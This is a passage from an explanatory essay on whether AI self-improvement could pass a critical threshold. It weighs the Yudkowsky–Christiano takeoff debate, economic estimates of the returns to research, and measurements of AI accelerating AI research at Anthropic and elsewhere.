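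Yudkowsky had anticipated a version of this objection, that learning to accumulate knowledge was a gain humans could make only once. He answered that we may have barely begun to make it. People share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and spend years in school relearning what others already know. AIs could copy complete skills from one another, or run thousands of copies of the best researcher. He also gave the counter-argument that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. The printing press is some evidence for his answer, because it seems to have brought large gains long after people had speech and writing.

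Another reply, from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution did not select them for it. Evolution favours individuals who leave more offspring, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group later gains enormously. When brains that could support technology happened to evolve, usefulness rose abruptly because evolution had not been selecting for it. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so they should find weak versions of the same abilities much earlier and improve them step by step.

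Ngo's post includes an exchange with another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, who defended this reply with an analogy. A physicist who starts learning abstract algebra after years of other mathematics will improve very fast. A graph of her skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because she had not been trying to learn it before.

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021 that the main point does not depend on what evolution selected for. He argued that a modest number of genetic changes turned a brain suited to chimpanzee life into one that could eventually build nuclear reactors, although selection had only rewarded things like chipping flint and outwitting rivals. He concluded that designs that generalise this widely must exist, and that a small change can lead to one. He accepted that an AI might first become general while still much weaker than a human, but thought this gave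 little indication of how long it would stay weak.

Ngo tested Christiano's reply by asking why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave 45 per cent to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that natural selection did not favour culture because it benefits individuals too little. Chimpanzees and other animals are evidence against this explanation, because they have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among close relatives. He gave 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve quickly, and 40 per cent to the possibility that culture is of little use until a species has other advanced skills. In that last case, an AI developer aiming directly for culture could still see a sudden gain.

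Christiano's reply also depends on AI developers continuing to find simple, powerful improvements as they become available. Ngo gave this a 30 per cent chance, since researchers can spend years looking in the wrong direction while computing power increases. He gave a 50 per cent chance to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. A reader multiplied the two and got a 15 per cent chance that Christiano was right. Ngo thought this conclusion was too strong, because he doubted that an argument several steps removed from AI should change anyone's mind much.

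He also proposed a cleaner test as a thought experiment, in which breeders select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until the monkeys build one. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than ours, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump similar to ours. The fossil record cannot settle the disagreement, because it contains only one species that built a civilisation and no case of selection for doing so.

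### Economic growth

The world economy provides a longer and better-measured record of people using their discoveries to make more discoveries. Supporters of the "combustion" scenario read the economy's roughly exponential growth over recent decades as a sign that k is just above 1.

In a 1998 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson modeled two million years of estimated world output as a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. He estimated that output doubled about every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years after industry spread. Farming thus sped up growth by a factor of about 250, and industry by about 60. Another speed-up in that range would cut today's doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

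Hanson's published forecasts are close to this. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he predicted a doubling time of a week to a month after a transition lasting "a few years at most". He also counted the appearance of animal brains as an earlier transition, and judged that another transition was perhaps already overdue. The forecast has little data behind it, because two speed-ups are too few to predict the next one reliably, and estimates of output before about 1800 depend heavily on guesses about population.

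The economist Michael Kremer explained the same long record as one continuous process rather than a series of steps. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, published in 1993, he began with the fact that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. For most of history better technology also led to more people, since populations grew until food ran short. Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size:

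(1/P)·dP/dt ∝ P, so dP/dt ∝ P².

This is the earlier growth equation with p = 2, so growth is faster than exponential. Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back a million years and found that growth rates did rise roughly in line with population until the twentieth century.

Kremer also drew on something close to a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. By about 1500, the Old World, which was the largest of these areas, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. This fits Kremer's model, but there are other explanations. For example, Eurasia had more plants and animals suited to farming, and a very small population can lose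 skills or die out by chance.

Kremer's result affects what we can infer about AI from recent growth. In his model, growth kept accelerating because new ideas led to more people, who produced more ideas. This feedback stopped in rich countries when people began using higher incomes to raise their living standards rather than to have more children. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. The steady exponential growth used as evidence that k is just above 1 therefore comes from an unusual period in which the economy could not readily turn output into more researchers.

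AI could restore the link between economic growth and the number of researchers. Hanson expected computers to run copies of human minds, which would let owners turn money into skilled workers almost immediately. A growing economy could then pay for more researchers, as growing populations once supplied them. The last century is therefore a poor guide to the maximum growth that reinvestment can produce, though p = 2 is not guaranteed, because ideas may get harder to find and copies may duplicate each other's work.

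Yudkowsky thought even this understated the difference, because people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. He expected extra copies to be the least valuable use of computing power, faster or larger minds to be more valuable, and better-designed minds to be the most valuable. He noted that no number of chimpanzees can do the work of one human.

Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a conversation he had with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's chart showed computers becoming a billion times as powerful as a human brain, with their power still doubling on the same schedule as before. Yudkowsky asked why that schedule should continue once such machines were doing the research. Kurzweil suggested that chip design might get harder at the same rate as the designers got smarter. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match so exactly.

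This dispute stems from a disagreement about when to trust a trend. Hanson favoured the "outside view", which predicts from how similar cases turned out, because people who reason from the details of their own case tend to be overconfident. Yudkowsky appealed to the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a trend observed under one policy may fail when the policy changes. For example, the trade-off between inflation and unemployment in the United States shifted once the central bank tried to exploit it. By the same reasoning, growth trends produced by unchanging brains may not continue if those brains change.

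Yudkowsky also complained that people taking the outside view choose different comparisons. Kurzweil chose computer chips, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online critic chose prophecies of a new world, which have always failed. This disagreement is a good reason to doubt any precise forecast from history, including Hanson's doubling times. But Yudkowsky gave no number of his own in his rejoinder. Nobody has ever reinvested in improving a brain, so the economic record cannot show how much doing so would add. Faster thinkers might also still spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

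### How often technologies jump

History can also show how often progress of any kind has been abrupt. Katja Grace led a survey of 37 technological trends, which AI Impacts published in 2020. The researchers collected suggestions of sudden progress and mostly studied trends where somebody expected to find it. They measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. They called a jump "large" if it equalled at least a century of progress at that rate, and "robust" if it stood out clearly despite gaps in the data and doubts about how to draw the earlier trend.

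They found ten events that met both conditions. One was the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean from days to minutes or hours. Others included the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919, the first nuclear weapons, and a material discovered in 1987 that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than any before it. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. On average, a trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years.

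Large jumps therefore do happen, but rarely. Taken at face value, the average implies that a given trend has about a 1 per cent chance of a large jump in any decade. The true figure for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends with jumps. The figure may be higher for AI if a new method can spread through software faster than a new bridge or ship can be built.

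The survey provides much less evidence about criticality. Most of the ten events happened when people switched to a different method, such as sending a message by wire instead of by ship. Even for nuclear weapons, Grace had earlier attributed most of the jump to the energy in the fuel rather than to the chain reaction's critical point. A feedback loop could also pass k = 1 without a large jump, since even a tenfold speed-up in research would fall far short of producing a century of progress in one step.

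### Mediocre predecessors

Christiano argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make. This argument does not depend on counting past cases.

It is very plausible that weaker systems will come before stronger ones, but this does not rule out a threshold. Chicago Pile-1 was subcritical until Weil's last pull on the control rod, and *Homo erectus* preceded modern humans but did not build even a small part of a space programme. The argument does not show that weaker systems will last long enough for anyone to respond, or that their effects will be proportional to their quality.

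Suppose people alone produce one unit of improvement every six months, and each unit causes k further units in the following six months. The more slowly k rises, the more research has sped up by the time k reaches 1. If k rises steadily from 0 to 1 over fifty years, research is then about 13 times as fast as people alone could manage. If the rise takes five years, research is 4.7 times as fast when k reaches 1, and if it takes one year, only 2.5 times as fast. In the one-year case, the first extra improvement doesn't appear until six months have passed.

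In all three cases AI visibly speeds up research before the threshold, as Christiano expected. But if k rises quickly, there is less time to notice the speedup, and the speedup is smaller because the improvements have not had time to build on each other. His argument therefore supports a gradual takeoff only if k rises gradually.

Christiano had an economic reason to expect AI to improve gradually. If a powerful AI is worth a huge investment, a version half as good should have been worth a smaller investment some months earlier, so companies will keep paying for each intermediate step. By the time AI can take over research, many well-funded competitors will already have made the easy improvements, leaving little room for one to leap ahead.

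Yudkowsky doubted that unfinished technologies earn rewards in proportion to how close they are to completion. The Wright brothers did not first build an aeroplane that flew 80 per cent slower than their successful one, and a year before Bitcoin, no digital currency with most of its ideas carried a tenth of its traffic. These examples show that the last missing piece can matter a lot. But he picked them because they were abrupt, and the AI Impacts survey suggests that they are unusual. Companies already earn large sums from AI that can do only part of a researcher's job, which makes Christiano's account of investment more plausible for AI than it would have been for aeroplanes in 1902. We cannot infer from this how much k will rise with each new model.

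## Statistical estimates of the returns to research

Economists have methods for measuring how much research it takes to make improvements in other fields. Several groups have applied these methods to AI software, for which fossils and old technologies cannot provide this measurement. The groups estimate r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this method to the American economy between 1948 and 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of about 0.27.

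This shortcut works best when both quantities have grown exponentially for a long time. If a team stays the same size, its cumulative research still grows, so its software can improve while its yearly effort stays flat. The shortcut would then divide by a growth rate of zero and give an infinite r.

### Why the threshold is at 1

More careful estimates use the growth law from Charles Jones's theory:

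(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ.

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency (A). On the right, I is the current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. (These letters are standard in economics and are unrelated to the β and λ of reactor physics.) The returns to research are r = λ/β.

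When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort is proportional to A, so Ord replaces I with A:

(1/A)·dA/dt ∝ A^(λ−β).

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β (r above 1) and falls if β is larger (r below 1). Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model AI labour in the same way.

Forethought illustrates the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, efficiency has doubled, and the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months for it, and progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need six weeks, and progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, since the second doubling takes more papers than the first. The break-even point is four papers, because the number of papers needed then doubles along with the number of AIs.

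The threshold for r is 1 only because hardware is held fixed. Erdil and colleagues also model an economy that reinvests its output in capital and uses that capital for research. Growth in that economy is explosive if r + α is above 1, where α measures how strongly output depends on capital. With α at one third, an r of 0.7 would be enough. An r below 1 for software would therefore rule out a software-only explosion, but not one that also involved building more computers.

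### The main estimates

The best-known study of falling research productivity is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. Its central estimate for the American economy corresponds to an r of about 0.32. To measure research effort, the economists divided national spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

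When Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data, they got an r of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056, assuming that extra research does not slow progress down. But they found very little evidence in the data that research effort affects productivity. Research effort and productivity had risen together so steadily that 67 years of figures were worth only about three for estimating β and λ separately, and a statistical test could not rule out a λ of zero. Spending on intellectual property may be a poor measure of the research that makes an economy more productive, which is a more likely explanation than research being useless.

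Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They had 255 measurements of its playing strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran on a shared platform. Doubling computing speed raises Stockfish's rating by about 100 Elo points, so they could convert its rating into efficiency. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of daily tests by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the full growth law gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

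The same data therefore put computer chess far above the threshold by one method and a little below it by the other. The lower figure is more reliable because the fitted model allows efficiency to improve even when the number of daily tests stays the same. But it is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so r could easily be 1 or a little higher.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each, the average rate at which efficiency improved over a period of years. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, with 90 per cent of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, then used each kind's figure to narrow it.

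| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error, and efficiency here means learning from fewer trials. SAT solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, within a set of limits.

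All four central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1. That result is also the least well supported of the four. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from a paper which reported that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and they assumed that hardware had doubled in power every two years. SAT solvers are also very different from modern AI. Computer vision is much more similar to it. At the low end of the interval for computer vision, each doubling of efficiency in the loop takes 16 per cent longer than the last, and at the high end each takes a third less time.

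Forethought's paper on the software explosion relies mainly on the computer vision estimate to argue that r is probably above 1. It also cites a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that found returns at least as high for large language models. However, the vision estimate concerns the compute needed to train an AI, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run each one. Forethought replies that developers can use more efficient training to build larger and more capable AIs. This is reasonable, but it means that the r estimated from the data differs slightly from the r used in the model.

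A companion paper, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is more cautious. It cites Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's estimate that r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting for such differences and for gains in capability. The paper gives about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop alone would accelerate once AI had taken it over, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. The chance rises to about 75 per cent if AI also designs better chips, and to 90 per cent if AI and robots build the factories as well.

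These later figures are largely judgements about the same few datasets, so their agreement with Erdil and colleagues does not independently confirm the result. They are consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' rough value of 1 and Tadepalli's 1.07 for efficiency, but none of these estimates is precise enough to show whether AI software is above or below the threshold.

### What counts as effort and progress

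The intervals in the table also understate the uncertainty, because they don't account for doubt about whether the number of authors is the right measure of research effort. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could measure research on chess programs by counting either the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Using it would lower the estimate of r, since the same progress would correspond to a larger increase in effort.

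Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Fast progress may attract people to a field, rather than result from their joining it. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes research effort but affects progress in no other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor in computer chess and could not find one.

The estimate depends just as much on how progress is measured. The computer vision estimate uses Epoch AI's finding that efficiency doubled every nine months. Forethought also cites OpenAI's estimate of a 16-month doubling time for training image-recognition programs between 2012 and 2019. If the number of researchers grew at the same rate in both periods, replacing nine months with 16 would lower the quick estimate of r from 1.45 to about 0.8.

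Language models matter most for self-improvement, but their rate of progress is uncertain too. An Epoch AI analysis of 2012 to 2023 found that training efficiency doubled about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of five to 14 months. That estimate excludes improvements made after the main stage of training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. The price of running a model of given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought uses a doubling time of six months as a compromise.

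If research inputs tripled each year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the quick method gives an r of 0.95 for an eight-month doubling time, with a range of 0.5 to 1.5 from uncertainty about progress alone. A six-month doubling time gives 1.26. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. That would put r at about 1.6, with a range from 0 to 3.6.

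### Research needs experiments as well as thinking

Even a reliable estimate of r for human researchers might not apply to AI researchers, because software research also needs computing power for experiments. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computers used to train a leading AI could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If a company went from a thousand human researchers to a hundred thousand AI researchers without buying more computers, each researcher would have at most a hundredth as much computing power for experiments as before.

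In a simple model, research effort is L^a·E^(1−a), where L is labour, E is the number of experiments and a is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose better software lets a company run more AI researchers but no more experiments. Doubling efficiency then doubles L but multiplies research effort by only 2^a, so r has to exceed 1/a, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate. If labour and experiments matter equally, a is ½ and r has to exceed 2, which is higher than every central estimate above except the one for SAT solvers.

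Growth in computing power may also have inflated the past estimates. Erdil and colleagues warn that counting researchers leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which also contributed to progress. In computer vision, their quick estimate implies that the number of researchers doubled about every 13 months. If computing power for experiments doubled every six months and mattered as much as labour, total research effort doubled about every eight months. The quick estimate of r then falls from 1.45 to 0.9, before accounting for any future shortage of experiments.

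Forethought's main reply is that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, L and E rise together and the threshold returns to 1. If doubling efficiency multiplies the number of experiments by only √2, the threshold is 1.33 when a is ½.

The strength of this reply depends on how large the models used in experiments have to be. A small model that once took a week to train may now take a day, so researchers can try seven times as many ideas on it. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones. If researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest in use, and companies use their efficiency gains to make those models more capable, the number of useful experiments may hardly increase.

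The formula itself may overestimate how much AI can speed up research. It assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments, even if each missing experiment takes more and more thinking to replace. There may be a point beyond which more thinking does not help, and progress would then be limited by how quickly experiments got cheaper. Past data are little help in finding such a point because companies have increased their staff and computing power together.

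The Stockfish estimate is a partial exception, because it measures effort by the number of tests instead of the number of people. If the number of tests per day is fixed, the fitted growth law predicts that efficiency will rise roughly as the square of time, which is far from explosive. A clever AI might learn more from each test than Stockfish's developers did, but progress would accelerate only if the AI kept increasing the amount it learned per test.

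### Thorstad's case from diminishing returns

Some critics think an explosion can be ruled out, or nearly so, without estimating r. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the claim that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says this claim is extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence, and he doubts it mainly because good ideas become harder to find.

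Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish in the shallows are caught first, and those left are deeper and warier. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

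He argues that using AIs as researchers would not solve this problem. They might cope better than people with the growing amount of knowledge a researcher has to learn, but the easy discoveries would still run out. Even a slow decline in research productivity would add up to a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

The argument shows that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Suppose β is ½ and λ is 1, so r is 2. After efficiency has doubled twenty times, the next doubling takes about a thousand times as much research as the first. But the computers can now run about a million times as many AI researchers, so that doubling takes about a thousandth as long as the first. The decline in research productivity compounds, as Thorstad says, but the growth in the workforce also compounds, and in this example it is faster.

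His chip example is a real case of this. An eighteenfold fall in productivity means that the industry needed eighteen times as much research to keep doubling the number of transistors every two years. Research effort therefore doubled just over four times in 43 years, while the number of transistors doubled more than twenty times, which gives a quick estimate of about 5 for r. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* likewise reports about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research on hardware. These returns are far above the threshold, even though chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find.

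Diminishing returns therefore do not guarantee that r is below 1. That depends on how quickly returns diminish, which has to be measured. The estimates of 0.25 to 0.32 for the whole American economy suggest that they diminish quickly enough there to keep r below 1. Thorstad's drug figures cannot settle the question, because a new drug does not increase the number of people looking for the next one.

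His other objections do not depend on r being low today. One is that a single bottleneck can hold back an entire process, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. In AI research, the bottleneck could be experiments, the supply of energy or the building of chip factories. Like Felten, he also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, and he adds Go, weather forecasting and protein folding to the example of chess. This argument is weaker against an explosion in efficiency, which does not require cleverer AIs.

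Thorstad's strongest point is about how long high returns would have to last. He criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for using one example, Alan Turing's contribution to early computing, to argue that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. A single observation from the start of a field, when the easy discoveries are still available, is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. An r estimated from ten or twenty years of human research has the same limitation.

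This is a good reason to doubt that an explosion would go on for long, but it does not justify Thorstad's view that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". A loop with r above 1 could make AI thousands of times as efficient before returns fell. No estimate of r can show whether AI would then be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

### Does r jump, drift or stay put?

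Returns must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits. Forethought estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that training could become about a trillion times more efficient after the first AI matches the best human experts. The estimate assumes that training this first AI would take 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses to learn, and that software could eventually become ten million times more efficient than human learning.

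A trillionfold gain is about forty doublings. The computer vision data cover about thirteen, a roughly ten-thousandfold rise in efficiency. Even if r was 1.44 throughout that period, it could fall below 1 long before software reached its limits. Thorstad shows how badly such an extrapolation can fail with the example of a well-known 1960 model of population growth, which fitted the past so well that its designers projected an infinite number of people by 2026.

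The estimates cannot show whether r fell, rose or jumped, because each method assumes that β and λ stayed constant over the whole period. For four of the five kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress, so they could not compare the returns in earlier and later years. Fermi, by contrast, measured his pile repeatedly as it grew and could see how far it was from the critical point.

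Stockfish is the only one of the five whose progress Erdil and colleagues could examine in detail. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. To fit the data, Erdil and colleagues had to allow for occasional large jumps in their model, and jumps this large were uncommon even in simulations of the fitted model. They treated the jump as an unusually lucky result from the same research process. The neural network might also have made later improvements easier to find, which would have raised r, but their model could not show this.

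The growth equations imply that a small drift across r = 1 would make little immediate difference, especially if λ is low. For Stockfish, λ is 0.392 and β is 0.476, so with AI doing all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency would take only 6 per cent longer than the one before. If λ were 1 and r were still 0.825, each would take 16 per cent longer. Predicting how quickly progress would speed up or slow down therefore requires knowing λ as well as r.

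A feedback loop can also have an r above 1 without being supercritical. The returns to research on chips were several times the threshold for four decades without causing an explosion, because people did most of the research and better chips did not create more people to do it. For software, r could likewise have been above 1 for years. The loop would then become supercritical when AI took over enough of the research, and r does not determine how abruptly that happens.

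## Measurements of AI systems that help to build AI

AI does a growing share of AI research, so researchers can now look for the feedback directly. Most published figures measure how much of the work AI does, how well it does particular tasks, or how fast new models improve. None of these figures is the multiplication factor k, but some narrow its possible range.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

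The simplest loop to measure is a program that makes itself faster. Yudkowsky gave the example of an optimising compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every way of speeding up a program. Suppose it works on its own code and becomes 20 per cent faster, so it can do 20 per cent more optimising in the same time. If the benefit is proportional, a second pass brings the total gain to 24 per cent and a third to 24.8 per cent, and the total never passes 25 per cent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2.

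EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could change much more about itself, including the rules it used to revise its rules of thumb. For example, it began with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to cases close to the extremes. It designed electronic circuits and became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its revisions led to fewer and fewer useful new ones, and Lenat could not get it improving again.

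EURISKO's k must therefore have fallen below 1, but the surviving accounts don't give the size of each gain, so nobody can say how far below. Lenat also removed bad rules himself, so some of the early progress was his.

Recent coding agents are better documented. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, describes an agent that edits its own software and tests each new version on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source programs. Over 80 iterations, the best version's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours an iteration, which is a very short generation time. But the average gain was less than 0.4 percentage points an iteration, and the agent's language model stayed the same throughout.

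The researchers also tried a version in which the original agent made all the changes, however good its descendants became. This version also improved, but by less. The comparison comes closer to measuring feedback than the rising score does, because the difference between the two runs is the part of the gain that came from better agents making better changes. Luck may explain some of that difference, since such runs are expensive to repeat.

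### The share of the work

The AI companies' loops include people, large training runs and thousands of experiments, so their figures are harder to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

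Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that none had reached AL5. Anthropic produced these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models to make the ratings.

A share of the work is not a multiplication factor, or even a speed-up. Suppose the tasks have to be done one after another, and Claude's 26 per cent would once have taken 26 per cent of the time. Even if Claude now does that part instantly, the other 74 per cent takes as long as before, so the whole process is at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

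That limit assumes that AI saves no time on the rest. If the 64 per cent of work at the "collaborates" level took half as long, the whole would take 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42 of the original time, making it 2.4 times as fast. But if supervising Claude took as long as doing the work, a high share would bring no speed-up. The index is consistent with all of these cases.

Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

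Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has explained why an eightfold rise in code need not mean an eightfold rise in research. If every piece of code also needs a fixed amount of other work, and that work used to take half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could only double code output. An eightfold rise suggests that much of the extra code needed little other work, or was not worth writing before. Anthropic gives an example of code that was not worth writing before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of error, and the supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they did not free four years for research.

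### Scores on research tasks

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The rise from 3 to 52 shows that Claude became much better at this kind of work, but it does not measure a loop, because each model started from the same slow code. Mythos Preview did not have to improve on what Opus 4 had already done. In a loop, earlier models would already have made the easy improvements. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it is not a speed-up in real training.

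Even a real speed-up of this size might have only a small effect on the total time needed to develop a model. Suppose that running such code takes a fifth of that time. Making the code 3 times as fast speeds up development by a factor of 1.15, and making it 52 times as fast speeds it up by only 1.24. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic says it has already met one such limit, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

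Another of Anthropic's experiments came closer to complete research. A group of Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents tried to close the gap between the strong model's performance with weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

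People had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. The poor transfer matters most here because, in Burtsev's model, a gain in research productivity counts towards R_AI only if it carries over to the next system, and a method that works only on small models does not carry over.

Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed each model the work up to that point and had it propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's. The best model won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher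 had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent. A laboratory that always followed the model's advice would therefore correct some mistakes but also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

### Is progress speeding up?

If stronger feedback were already having a large effect, models should be improving faster than they used to. The best public measure of their improvement is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, the highest score has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024.

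The index had started rising faster before that, in about April 2024. AI is very unlikely to have been the main cause, because Claude's share of Anthropic's code was still in the low single digits ten months later. A faster rise in scores is therefore not enough to show that feedback has strengthened.

The steady slope since then is evidence against strong feedback, because AI's role in research grew greatly over the same period. Weaker feedback could still have existed, since progress can stay at the same speed if AI's growing help offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The public index also leaves out models that companies use internally but have not released.

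Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, includes such models. Its safety policy also sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than extra computing power, is the reason.

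In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. In September, Anthropic again reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report published with the model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, gives the card's estimate as a factor of at least 1.5.

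Outside researchers at METR have since spent 11 weeks working with internal records, unreleased models' scores and staff interviews for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The AECI estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster and so could not be the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

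This is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. According to thezvi, one could still argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed.

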